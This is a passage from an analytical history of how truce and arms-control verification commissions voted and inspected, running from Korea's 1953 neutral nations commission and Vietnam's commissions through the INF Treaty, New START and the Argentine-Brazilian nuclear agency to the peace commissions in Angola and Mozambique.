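In the North, inspectors at the ports saw little traffic and could check only what the authorities had announced. According to Jonsson, they had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. The Swedish delegate told the commission that the teams in the North had "seen and heard nothing". Only four of the ten mobile teams went out in 1953. In February 1954, the Swedish delegate asked whether the commission was supposed to send teams to the North only when North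 Korea admitted a violation.

Inspections in the South worked better at first, but from April 1954 the UN Command imposed restrictions similar to those in the North. Inspectors there could no longer see original documents and had to apply in advance to check troop rotations. Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation in 1956, wrote in his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (published as Real, 2023), that security measures had practically frozen inspection work in the southern ports and that this was hard to reconcile with the armistice. The UN Command proposed that inspectors look at some sites from a helicopter instead of on the ground. Real noticed that the Polish and Czechoslovak members hardly ever exploited these restrictions, probably because they wanted above all to preserve the commission.

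South Korea's government had not signed the armistice and regarded the commission as a nest of communist spies. According to United Nations records of a later debate, South Korea's provost marshal told the Polish and Czechoslovak members in a letter of November 1954 to leave the country peacefully within a week. Real believed that the UN Command's security measures were meant mainly to prevent clashes between inspectors and South Koreans.

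Even full access to the ports would have left large gaps in inspection. Sven Grafström, the first head of the Swedish delegation, thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five. A side could smuggle in aircraft without winning a vote about Sinuiju if it could land them somewhere else.

### The end of port inspections

Switzerland and Sweden tried to shrink the commission by agreement. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956), the UN Command agreed in August 1955 to cut the port teams from five to three in each zone. In October the Swiss and Swedes proposed moving the remaining teams to the demilitarized zone. The communist side rejected this and in January 1956 offered to keep one team in each zone.

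There was also some talk of adding a member to break ties. Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador to North Korea, recorded his Chinese colleague Pan Zili's account of the Swiss position in *Journal of Soviet Ambassador to the DPRK V. I. Ivanov*. The Swiss apparently wanted an odd number of members so that the commission could make decisions, and more powers to carry them out. Three days later, Ivanov noted that Pan could not explain why this differed from the Swedish position, so the idea may have been garbled on its way to Pyongyang. Poland's government told the Swedes that it would accept changes only within the existing agreements. Pan preferred a smaller commission whose members were unanimous.

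American officials had meanwhile considered ending the inspections in the South themselves. Sebald listed this as one option in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, blaming the communist side's failure to report and obstruction by the Czech and Polish members. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the commission's activities in its territory. On the evening of 8 June it sent a letter ordering the three southern teams to leave the next day. The commission met after midnight and voted unanimously to withdraw its teams from both halves of Korea.

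The UN Command justified the suspension by comparing the armistice to a contract. According to the State Department's summary of the Command's August 1956 report to the United Nations, one party could stop performing certain provisions while the other was in default on them. But under the armistice, the terms stayed in force until both sides agreed to change them. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 819th Meeting* (1957), Poland's delegate called the suspension a serious violation and denied that the Polish and Czechoslovak members had hindered the commission's work. The American delegate replied that they had acted as "Communist agents", and cited Swiss and Swedish evidence that North Korea had hampered the teams. South Korea's delegate complained that the commission had given the communists a veto.

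Obstruction was probably not the only reason for the decision. Real observed that most of the UN Command's charges against the Polish and Czechoslovak members dated from before the summer of 1955. Zala and colleagues point to another motive. The United States was considering strengthening forces in South Korea in response to reports of a North Korean build-up, which the commission would have had to record as a breach by the UN Command. In June 1957, a month after Dulles spoke publicly of sending atomic warheads to South Korea, the Command also stopped observing the ban on new weapons. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to condemn this, but the Swiss and Swedes said it was outside the commission's mandate, and the members could not agree.

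After 1956 the commission mostly studied figures that the two sides chose to send it. It also became a useful channel between them. After North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, for example, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates helped with unofficial contacts. North Korea stopped cooperating with the Military Armistice Commission in 1991, when a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior member. It then expelled the supervisory commission's Czech delegation in 1993 and its Polish one in 1995. The supervisory commission can act only with equal numbers from both pairs, so Sweden and Switzerland can meet but cannot take decisions. Poland is still a member. The three countries held their annual consultations in Warsaw on 14 April 2026, and the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (2026) maintains in a joint statement that it plays a "crucial role" in preserving the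 armistice. Any such role must come from its presence and contacts, because it has inspected no ports for seventy years.

### Vietnam's commission of three

A year after the Korean armistice, France and the communist-led Viet Minh ended their war in Indochina. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954) drew a provisional line across the country, and the Viet Minh's army was to regroup north of it. An International Commission of Canada, India and Poland, chaired by India, was to supervise the truce. India belonged to neither camp, so this commission had a tie-breaker, which Korea's lacked.

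Time's *Terms of Surrender* reported that the commission would have fixed inspection teams in fourteen towns. Its mobile teams could move freely near the borders, the dividing line and the demilitarized zone, but needed the local zone commander's consent to go anywhere else. The inspected party could therefore refuse entry there to a team that a majority of the commission had voted to send.

The commission normally adopted recommendations by majority vote, so two of its three members could decide. Article 42 of the agreement required unanimity on violations, or threats of violations, that might restart the war, which gave each member a veto. The article named two kinds: an army's refusal to make the movements in the regroupment plan, and an armed incursion into the other side's zone, waters or airspace.

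Despite this veto, the majority could still report its view. If the members could not agree on one of the matters in Article 42, they had to send majority and minority reports to the governments that had taken part in the Geneva peace conference, including China, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The commission also had to tell those governments if anyone hindered its work. Under the conference's final declaration, reproduced by Fordham University (1954), the governments agreed only to consult one another about what to do. They had no vote or procedure for enforcing a finding.

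*The Final Declarations of the Geneva Conference* (1954; Vassar College) provided for elections across Vietnam in July 1956, supervised by representatives of the commission's three member states. The political settlement failed early because South Vietnam's government, which had not signed the truce, refused to hold the elections.

### The 1962 report and the Polish dissent

By the early 1960s a communist insurgency was spreading in South Vietnam, and the United States was sending more advisers and equipment to its government. On 2 June 1962 the commission sent a special report to Britain and the Soviet Union, the co-chairs of the Geneva conference. The majority, India and Canada, found evidence that North Vietnam had sent armed and unarmed personnel, weapons and supplies into the South to support attacks on the government there. They also found that South Vietnam had broken the truce by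 accepting more military aid than it allowed, and that the American military presence amounted to an alliance in fact, though not in name.

Poland's delegation dissented from the findings against North Vietnam and treated the American build-up as the real danger. Because the findings did not require a unanimous vote, Poland could attach its disagreement to the commission's report but could not keep the findings out.

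In February 1965, after American and South Vietnamese aircraft had bombed North Vietnam, the commission's majority shifted to India and Poland, which reported on the air strikes. Canada added a minority statement objecting that their account left out North Vietnam's part in the fighting. Canada and Poland took opposite sides, as expected, so India's vote decided the commission's position.

A neutral third member therefore made verdicts possible, including some that embarrassed both sides, but did not make anyone comply. Britain and the Soviet Union took no effective joint action on the 1962 report. North Vietnam kept sending men and supplies south, and the number of American military personnel in South Vietnam rose to about 11,000 by the end of that year.

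### Unanimity in 1973

The Paris agreement of January 1973 ended direct American involvement in the war and set a ceasefire throughout South Vietnam for midnight GMT on 27 January. It also created a new commission of Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland. The commission again had two members acceptable to each camp and no tie-breaker, but this time the negotiators required unanimity.

A report counted as the commission's own only if all four members agreed to it, so any one member could block an official finding. That member could not stop the others from saying what they had seen, because the commission forwarded its members' different views to the parties. The commission was supposed to investigate violations when a party asked, but it generally had to act by consultation and unanimity, so reluctant members could also hold up investigations.

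Canada had spent almost nineteen years on the earlier commission and joined this one only for a trial period. Its delegation spoke openly to the press about what it saw, partly to get around the unanimity rule. It complained that the Hungarian and Polish members blocked investigations or refused to endorse findings that would have embarrassed the communist side. In April a missile brought down one of the commission's helicopters, killing everyone aboard, including a Canadian officer.

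On 29 May 1973 Canada announced that it would leave the commission, and its delegation had gone by the end of July. The foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, had concluded that the commission could not do the job the agreement gave it. Canada objected to the voting, but it also objected that the parties were still fighting and showed little interest in using the commission to stop. Iran took Canada's seat, and the commission remained in place until North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

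### Were the voting rules to blame?

The three commissions make a rough experiment, because the camps were similar and the voting rules were not.

| Commission | Western-leaning members | Communist members | Neutral member | Votes needed | Blocking group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea, 1953 | Sweden, Switzerland | Poland, Czechoslovakia | none | majority of votes cast | 2 |
| Vietnam, 1954, most questions | Canada | Poland | India | 2 of 3 | 2 |
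| Vietnam, 1954, questions under Article 42 | Canada | Poland | India | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Vietnam, 1973, reports | Canada, Indonesia | Hungary, Poland | none | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The evidence favours the explanation that the commissions failed mainly because the parties no longer wanted to keep the terms being checked, rather than because of the voting rules. If voting rules had been the main cause, the 1954 commission should have done much better than the other two. It produced clearer findings, but the truce it supervised still broke down. In Korea, the members started to agree on reports in 1954 under the same voting rule, once China decided it wanted the commission to survive. The UN Command then ended the port inspections without needing anyone's vote.

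That explanation works best applied to one term at a time. Both sides in Korea broadly wanted the ceasefire, and it has lasted without port inspections. But neither wanted to be bound by the arms limits while it suspected the other of evading them. In Vietnam, both sides still hoped to win control of the South, and no commission could have reconciled those aims.

The voting rules still did some harm. The tie over Uiju gave North Korea time to prepare, and the lack of joint findings made violations harder to prove. Jonsson notes that in 1955 American officials easily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile, but had more trouble proving North Korean violations well enough to justify dropping the arms limit. Carl Stucki, who headed the Swiss delegation before Real, concluded in his 1956 report, *Bericht von Minister Carl Stucki über seine Tätigkeit*, that the commission could do no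 useful work worth mentioning. He blamed this partly on institutional defects in the armistice agreement and partly on the unclear relations between the UN Command, the United States and South Korea.

The Swiss reportedly suggested adding a fifth member to the commission in Korea. This would probably have got the team to Uiju sooner and given the commission a finding to publish. It might also have led to findings against the UN Command, giving the Command even more reason to want the inspectors gone. But it would not have given inspectors access to the airfield's log or put them near the places where weapons could enter unseen.

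## Two-party commissions without a vote, from 1972 to the end of New START

In Korea and Vietnam, the belligerents gave seats to other countries. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear forces in 1972, they set up a commission with only their own two delegations and no voting rule. A voting rule would have been useless because two equal blocs cannot outvote each other. For each kind of decision, they could only let either side act without the other's consent or require both to agree.

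From 1987, American-Soviet treaties gave each side a right to inspect that no commission had to approve, and left other questions to commissions that could act only if both sides agreed. Argentina and Brazil adopted a similar design in 1991, with a joint agency to run the inspections.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The 1972 SALT I agreements were the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither allowed inspections. Each side relied on its own national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, the two governments agreed during the talks that a permanent joint body would probably help them carry out the agreements and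 discuss compliance. They established the commission on 21 December 1972.

Under the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations, an American and a Soviet commissioner took turns presiding. They were supposed to tell each other the topics in advance when possible, but either could raise any matter within the commission's remit at a meeting, so neither side could keep a complaint off the agenda, though it could refuse to act on it. The commission met in private at least twice a year and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

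Much of the Standing Consultative Commission's work was filling gaps in the treaties. For example, it wrote procedures for dismantling old launchers and reached an understanding on which test ranges the ABM Treaty referred to. Both governments wanted these questions answered, so the need for both to agree did little harm.

The commission also handled complaints fairly well in its early years. American officials asked about new Soviet silos that looked like missile launchers. The Soviet side explained that they were launch-control centres, and later intelligence supported this. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling 51 old launchers and agreed to a new deadline. In every case Washington raised in those years, the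 Soviet Union either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased American concern.

Privacy probably helped, because a government could change its behaviour without publicly admitting that it had broken a treaty. It also meant outsiders could not tell a settled complaint from an ignored one. By 1985 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was comparing the commission to a carpet under which the Soviets swept their violations.

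### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could also help guide a missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The United States raised it in the commission that autumn. The Soviet side replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere.

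The commission could not send inspectors to check that answer, or issue a finding on it, without Soviet consent. The satellites showed the radar's location and the direction it faced, but not its intended purpose. President Reagan's administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later dropped the words "almost certainly". The Soviet Union responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and England.

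The commission could still agree on other things in the meantime. In its spring 1985 session, it produced two understandings, one about the ABM Treaty and one about a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government let three members of the US Congress and their experts walk around the unfinished radar and photograph it in September 1987. Construction stopped that autumn. The Reagan administration kept up the pressure by refusing to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle it without conditions, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that it had been a plain violation.

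Six years passed between detection and admission. A neutral member with a casting vote might have produced a finding much sooner, since there was little doubt about the radar's location and direction. But the United States reached its own verdict within months, and an official one seems unlikely to have persuaded the Soviet leaders of 1984.

The commission grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) reproduces a statement from the commission's 55th session. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all been taking part since 1993. The commission's work on the ABM Treaty ended when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

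### Inspection by right: the INF Treaty

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (U.S. State Department, 1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. It also gave each country the right to inspect the other's listed missile sites. The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, but the commission had no say in whether an inspection took place.

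| Type of inspection | Purpose | Minimum notice before arrival in the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | check the declared numbers at the start | 16 hours |
| Elimination | watch the destruction of missiles | 72 hours |
| Close-out | confirm that a site had stopped treaty-related work | 16 hours |
| Short-notice | check current and former sites, within a yearly quota | 16 hours |
| Portal monitoring | watch the gate of one factory in each country | permanent presence |

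Under the INF Treaty, a party requesting a short-notice inspection had to announce that a team was coming, but not where it would go. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to take it there. There was no meeting at which the hosts could argue for more time, as North Korea had done in the commission to gain almost two days at Uiju.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the quota of short-notice inspections as up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could therefore carry out at most 185 over the treaty's thirteen years of inspections. Some American missiles were in Western Europe and some Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which might have given the host governments a veto, so Washington and Moscow obtained their consent before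 the treaty took effect.

The permanent teams watched a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and an American rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, which submitted the treaty to the US Senate, explains that these plants were chosen because Votkinsk had assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not, while the Utah plant used to make stages of the banned Pershing II. The first stages of the two Soviet missiles looked much alike from outside. Up to thirty inspectors lived at each plant. They measured what came out of the gate, and at Votkinsk they could have a few missile containers opened each year.

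Some details still needed agreement. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed over how the Americans could use an X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and the Soviet plant shipped several missiles without letting inspectors scan them. The governments then agreed on a procedure, and scanning went ahead. Relations at the plant were otherwise good. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the work there led to at least half a dozen marriages, mostly between American inspectors and Soviet interpreters.

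By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, and had carried out hundreds of inspections to check it.

But the treaty gave no right to visit an undeclared site. The Reagan administration had wanted inspections "anywhere, anytime" but withdrew the idea in 1987, when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it. American intelligence agencies and defence companies had realised that Soviet inspectors could choose to visit their sites too. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, let a party ask its joint commission for a special visit elsewhere, but the other party could decline and propose another way to answer the concern. These treaties gave automatic inspection rights only at sites the inspected party had listed, and a challenge inspection anywhere else still needed both sides' agreement.

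Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it could rely only on satellites, other intelligence and the Special Verification Commission. The commission discussed the accusation in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign officers to view a missile container, but the Americans stayed away because they thought the display proved nothing about the missile's range. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States gave notice of withdrawal in February and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. The old inspection quota might not have helped, since it would not have covered a new missile at a site Russia had never declared.

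### Eighteen inspections a year

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were Type One inspections, for bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, for sites with only non-deployed weapons. The first START treaty had allowed 28 a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the cut was smaller than it looked, because Russia had fewer sites by then and one Type One inspection covered what had previously taken two.

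The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how a Type One inspection worked. The hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The visitors chose one missile, and the hosts let them count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide what they looked like, provided the number was still obvious, which is an example of managed access.

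Inspecting one missile at a time worked mainly by making false declarations risky. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten and inspectors picked ten missiles at random over a year. The chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If Russia had overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance would fall to about 18%. Inspections on this scale could therefore deter large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating.

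Both countries used nearly all the inspections they were allowed before inspections stopped in March 2020. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011. The total stood at 328 in February 2023, and nine complete years at 18 inspections per country come to 324.

The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission met 19 times in the same period. Its work was mostly technical. For instance, its *Agreement Number 1* (2012) sets procedures for demonstrating the equipment that plays back data from missile tests. The parties also had to agree in the commission each year on the number of tests for which they would exchange such data. If they failed to agree, they exchanged none, whereas inspections needed no yearly decision.

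### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia halted inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Beginning in mid-2021, they discussed how to restart them but could not agree. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* explains that Russia relied on a provision in the treaty's protocol meant for temporary exemptions in exceptional cases, and complained that its own inspectors could not get proper access to American sites. Sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had complicated their travel. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, the State Department's spokesman replied that the sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections in the United States.

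The commission existed to settle practical disputes like this one, and it arranged to meet in Egypt in late November. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, Russia called off the meeting at the last minute on orders from the highest political level. On 31 January 2023 the United States told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance. Three weeks later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, although the treaty had a procedure only for withdrawal. He said that Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, and that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while they did so.

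Russia then stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in March and most notifications in June. It also closed its sites to Russian inspectors (U.S. State Department, 2023) but kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. These measures roughly matched Russia's and did not change Russian policy. Fred Iklé had warned in 1961 that merely restoring the balance would not deter a violator.

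In its report for 2024, the U.S. State Department expressed high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale that year. But it found that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. In the department's view, the United States lost information from inspections and data that satellites could not provide, although that information would not have removed all the uncertainty.

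### What has replaced New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, without inspections, if the United States did the same. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington had not formally answered when the treaty lapsed, and that President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Trump wanted China included, but China refused. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both countries saw the need to start negotiating quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

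As of early December 2026, nothing has replaced the treaty's inspections, data exchanges and joint commission. Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first such meeting, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, from the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, points out that the declaration set no dates, ceilings or means of verification. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks between two or three countries, as Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) reported. A week later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three governments had not yet planned separate consultations, though their foreign ministries could arrange further steps,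 according to Башинформ's *Ушаков* (2026).

Washington and Moscow still have some older, more modest arrangements that don't involve on-site inspections. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that they warn each other of missile launches and run crisis centres that exchange messages around the clock. It suggests that China could join both.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

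Mutual nomination has worked best in South America. In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each built plants that could have led to a bomb and were not covered by international inspectors. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify compliance.

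A four-member commission directs the agency. Each government names two members, usually a diplomat and a senior nuclear official, and there are no neutral members. The commission supervises a small secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, where the top post alternates every year between an Argentine and a Brazilian. It also draws up the list of inspectors from names the two governments propose.

Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Most work for their own country's nuclear authorities and join the agency for individual missions, during which they answer only to its secretariat. They compare each plant's records with the material there to make sure none is missing. The commission does not vote on each visit, because routine inspections follow from the agreement. If inspectors find something wrong, the commission tells the government concerned, which has to correct it. After a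 serious breach, the other country may suspend or end the agreement and inform the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

In a purely mutual inspection system, two friendly neighbours might cover for each other. The two countries and their agency therefore signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1991, which took effect in 1994 and placed all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection as well. The two agencies plan visits together and share equipment, but each has to reach its own conclusion.

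The arrangement ran into a dispute in 2004, when Brazil was about to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil had put screens around the centrifuges to protect their design, and the IAEA wanted a better view. After months of negotiation, Brazil kept the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and valves, so that they could account for the uranium going in and out.

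Argentina and Brazil had several reasons to accept this arrangement. They had settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979, and elected governments replaced military rule in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents toured each other's most sensitive plants, so each country had already shown the other much of what formal inspectors would later see. Civilian leaders also wanted more control over their armed forces' nuclear projects, and foreign suppliers were increasingly unwilling to sell nuclear technology to countries without full inspections. Mutual inspections were easier to defend at home than joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries considered discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. Argentina nevertheless joined the treaty in 1995, and Brazil in 1998.

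Coe and Vaynman's argument about the risks of openness fits this case well. By 1991 neither Argentina nor Brazil expected a war with the other, so inspectors could learn little that would endanger the country they visited. This also limits what more hostile rivals can learn from ABACC, since its commission has never had to deal with a government openly determined to keep inspectors out.

### Rights, satellites and good relations

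Automatic rights clearly made a difference in ordinary years. Russia and the United States kept using their full New START quotas after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when either side could easily have used a right to refuse requests as leverage. In the deterrence formula from the discussion of Dresher's game, an automatic right sets s, the chance that a request survives the vote, at one, but only while the inspected party keeps to the treaty. In 2022 Russia closed its bases to inspectors without needing a vote, and the right to inspect failed as completely as the yearly exchange of test data, which had always required consent. The main remaining advantage was that the refusal was itself a clear violation, and the United States could say so within six months.

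National technical means, such as satellites, provided much of the verification that inspections did not. SALT I lasted without inspections because it limited things that satellites could see, such as silos and large radars, and satellites also detected the prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), points out that the American finding about Russia's warheads in 2024 came from national technical means too. Treaties also made satellite monitoring easier. After permanent monitoring at Votkinsk ended in 2009, New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant, so the United States knew when to look.

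The political relationship was probably the most important of the three factors. The INF inspections began while Gorbachev was seeking better relations, and the Argentine and Brazilian ones followed a decade of reconciliation. New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea, which shows that inspections can survive poor relations if both governments still value the treaty. By 2023 Russia was openly linking inspections to the war in Ukraine, and FAS doubts that nuclear arms control can again be kept separate from other disputes.

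Analysts disagree about what should follow New START. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, wants a new American–Russian treaty that concentrates on inspections and shared information and leaves out numerical limits. FAS considers it implausible that any of the three powers will admit the others' inspectors soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton have instead proposed that the three countries agree to make their missile launchers and bombers easier to count from space. That might work for launchers and bombers, but satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

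## Joint commissions in civil-war settlements since 1989

Argentina and Brazil kept their armies while their inspectors visited each other's nuclear plants, but a government and a rebel movement that negotiate an end to a civil war usually promise to disband or merge their armies within a year or two. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in 1997 that such wars seldom end by negotiation because a side that disarms as promised has little to defend itself with if its rival has cheated.

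Early settlements after the Cold War often relied on joint commissions in which the two warring parties decided everything by consensus. Later agreements had outsiders investigate violations and chair the meetings, and some from 2002 onward also let the chair settle disagreements. The parties kept their own seats throughout, unlike in the truce commissions of Korea and Indochina, where third countries did most of the inspecting.

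### Angola's two commissions

The Angolan government and the rebel movement UNITA had been at war since independence in 1975. In May 1991 they signed the Bicesse Accords, which the UN Security Council circulated as *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991). Both armies were to gather in about fifty camps by 1 August 1991, and a single new army was to replace them by the elections due in the autumn of 1992.

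A Joint Verification and Monitoring Commission ruled on alleged violations of the ceasefire. The Angolan government and UNITA were its only members and took turns in the chair. Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union attended as observers, and the UN was an invited guest. Every decision needed the agreement of both parties. If they disagreed, the question went to a higher body, the Joint Political-Military Commission. It had the same two members and the same consensus rule, so a party that had blocked a finding in the lower commission could block it again.

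Monitoring groups with 8 to 12 people from each side watched the camps, ports and airfields. Either side could call a special meeting about a suspected violation, but the commission decided whether to send a special investigating team, so the accused side could block it. UN observers checked that the monitoring groups were doing their job and helped them investigate, but had no vote. The commission's rulings bound both parties but stayed confidential unless one of the two commissions released them.

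The ceasefire held well for more than a year. *Portuguese mediation and the peace talks*, from the Lisbon research institute IEEI, rates the ceasefire very highly despite clashes in two provinces in the summer of 1992. UN Peacekeeping reports that the parties settled many incidents through the joint bodies. UNITA walked out of the higher commission on 11 September 1991, accusing the government of breaking the agreement, and returned six days later, according to *Verification* from the Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame project that tracks how parties carry out peace agreements.

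### What remained unverified before the vote

Police monitoring was among the largest gaps. Joint teams were supposed to check that the police stayed neutral, but by October 1991 the two sides had not set any up. The teams that eventually formed depended almost entirely on the UN for transport and communications. UNITA accused the government of moving soldiers into a new riot police force, and the joint bodies were poorly placed to check this.

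Demobilisation was also far behind schedule. The government was slow to bring its troops into the camps, while UNITA assembled most of its men but was slow to release them. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* gives the following figures for 2 September 1992, four weeks before the vote.

| Army | Soldiers demobilised | Share of the army |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | 54,737 | 45% |
| UNITA | 7,257 | 24% |
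| Both | 61,994 | 41% |

These percentages imply that about 67,000 government soldiers and 23,000 UNITA soldiers had yet to demobilise. By 7 October the government had demobilised about 80% of its army, leaving roughly 24,000 soldiers, while UNITA had released a much smaller share. In five weeks the government had given up most of its advantage in numbers, which is the danger Walter described, though it still had its police.

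UN observers had taken over the regular counting of troops and weapons in the camps with both parties' consent, so no vote was needed to obtain the counts. The UN published the September figures before the election. That month The Independent reported that only 1,500 of a planned 40,000 soldiers had joined the new army, which the parties formally created two days before the polls opened.

UNITA lost the parliamentary vote by 34% to 54%. In the presidential vote, its leader, Jonas Savimbi, won 40% and President José Eduardo dos Santos just under 50%, so a second round was required. Savimbi alleged massive fraud. Investigators visited all 18 provinces and found no conclusive evidence of enough fraud to change the result. Eleven former UNITA generals left the new army in October, UNITA began seizing towns, and heavy fighting broke out in the capital on 31 October. By January 1993 the joint monitoring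 system had collapsed, and the UN had evacuated 45 of its 67 posts.

A neutral chair with a casting vote could have declared UNITA in breach during the summer, but this would have given the governments involved little new information. Someone would also have had to be willing to postpone the election. Both parties expected to win it, according to *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), so neither had much reason to ask for a delay. The study attributes the return to war mainly to the parties' lack of will to disarm, especially UNITA's, and to a lesser extent to the small UN mission, which had 350 unarmed military observers and no troops.

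### The UN takes the chair in Mozambique

Mozambique's government and the rebel movement Renamo signed their peace agreement on 4 October 1992, as Angola's was collapsing. A commission chaired by the UN would supervise Mozambique's agreement. Renamo had wanted a large UN role, partly because dealing with the UN would raise its own standing. The government wanted a small one, to avoid raising Renamo's standing and to protect its own sovereignty. UNIDIR recounts that the two sides were still negotiating over who would chair the various commissions the night before the signing.

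Mozambique's Supervisory and Monitoring Commission included the government, Renamo, the UN, the Organisation of African Unity and several foreign states. It had the power to interpret the peace agreement and settle disputes. But the *General Peace Agreement for Mozambique* (1992), which the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic organisation, helped mediate, required the commission to decide "by consensus between the two Parties". The UN's chairman ran the meetings but could not break a tie, so either the government or Renamo could block a decision, as either side could in Angola.

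The larger change was that UN personnel investigated alleged violations themselves. Under the ceasefire protocol, also published by the Community of Sant'Egidio, they had complete freedom of movement and reported the violations they could substantiate. A separate ceasefire commission, also under a UN chair, ruled on complaints. Each side had to give the UN regular inventories of its troops and weapons, every fifteen days after the first month. The UN was also to control the warehouses where the weapons went. A party could therefore refuse to endorse a finding, but it had no vote on whether the UN investigated.

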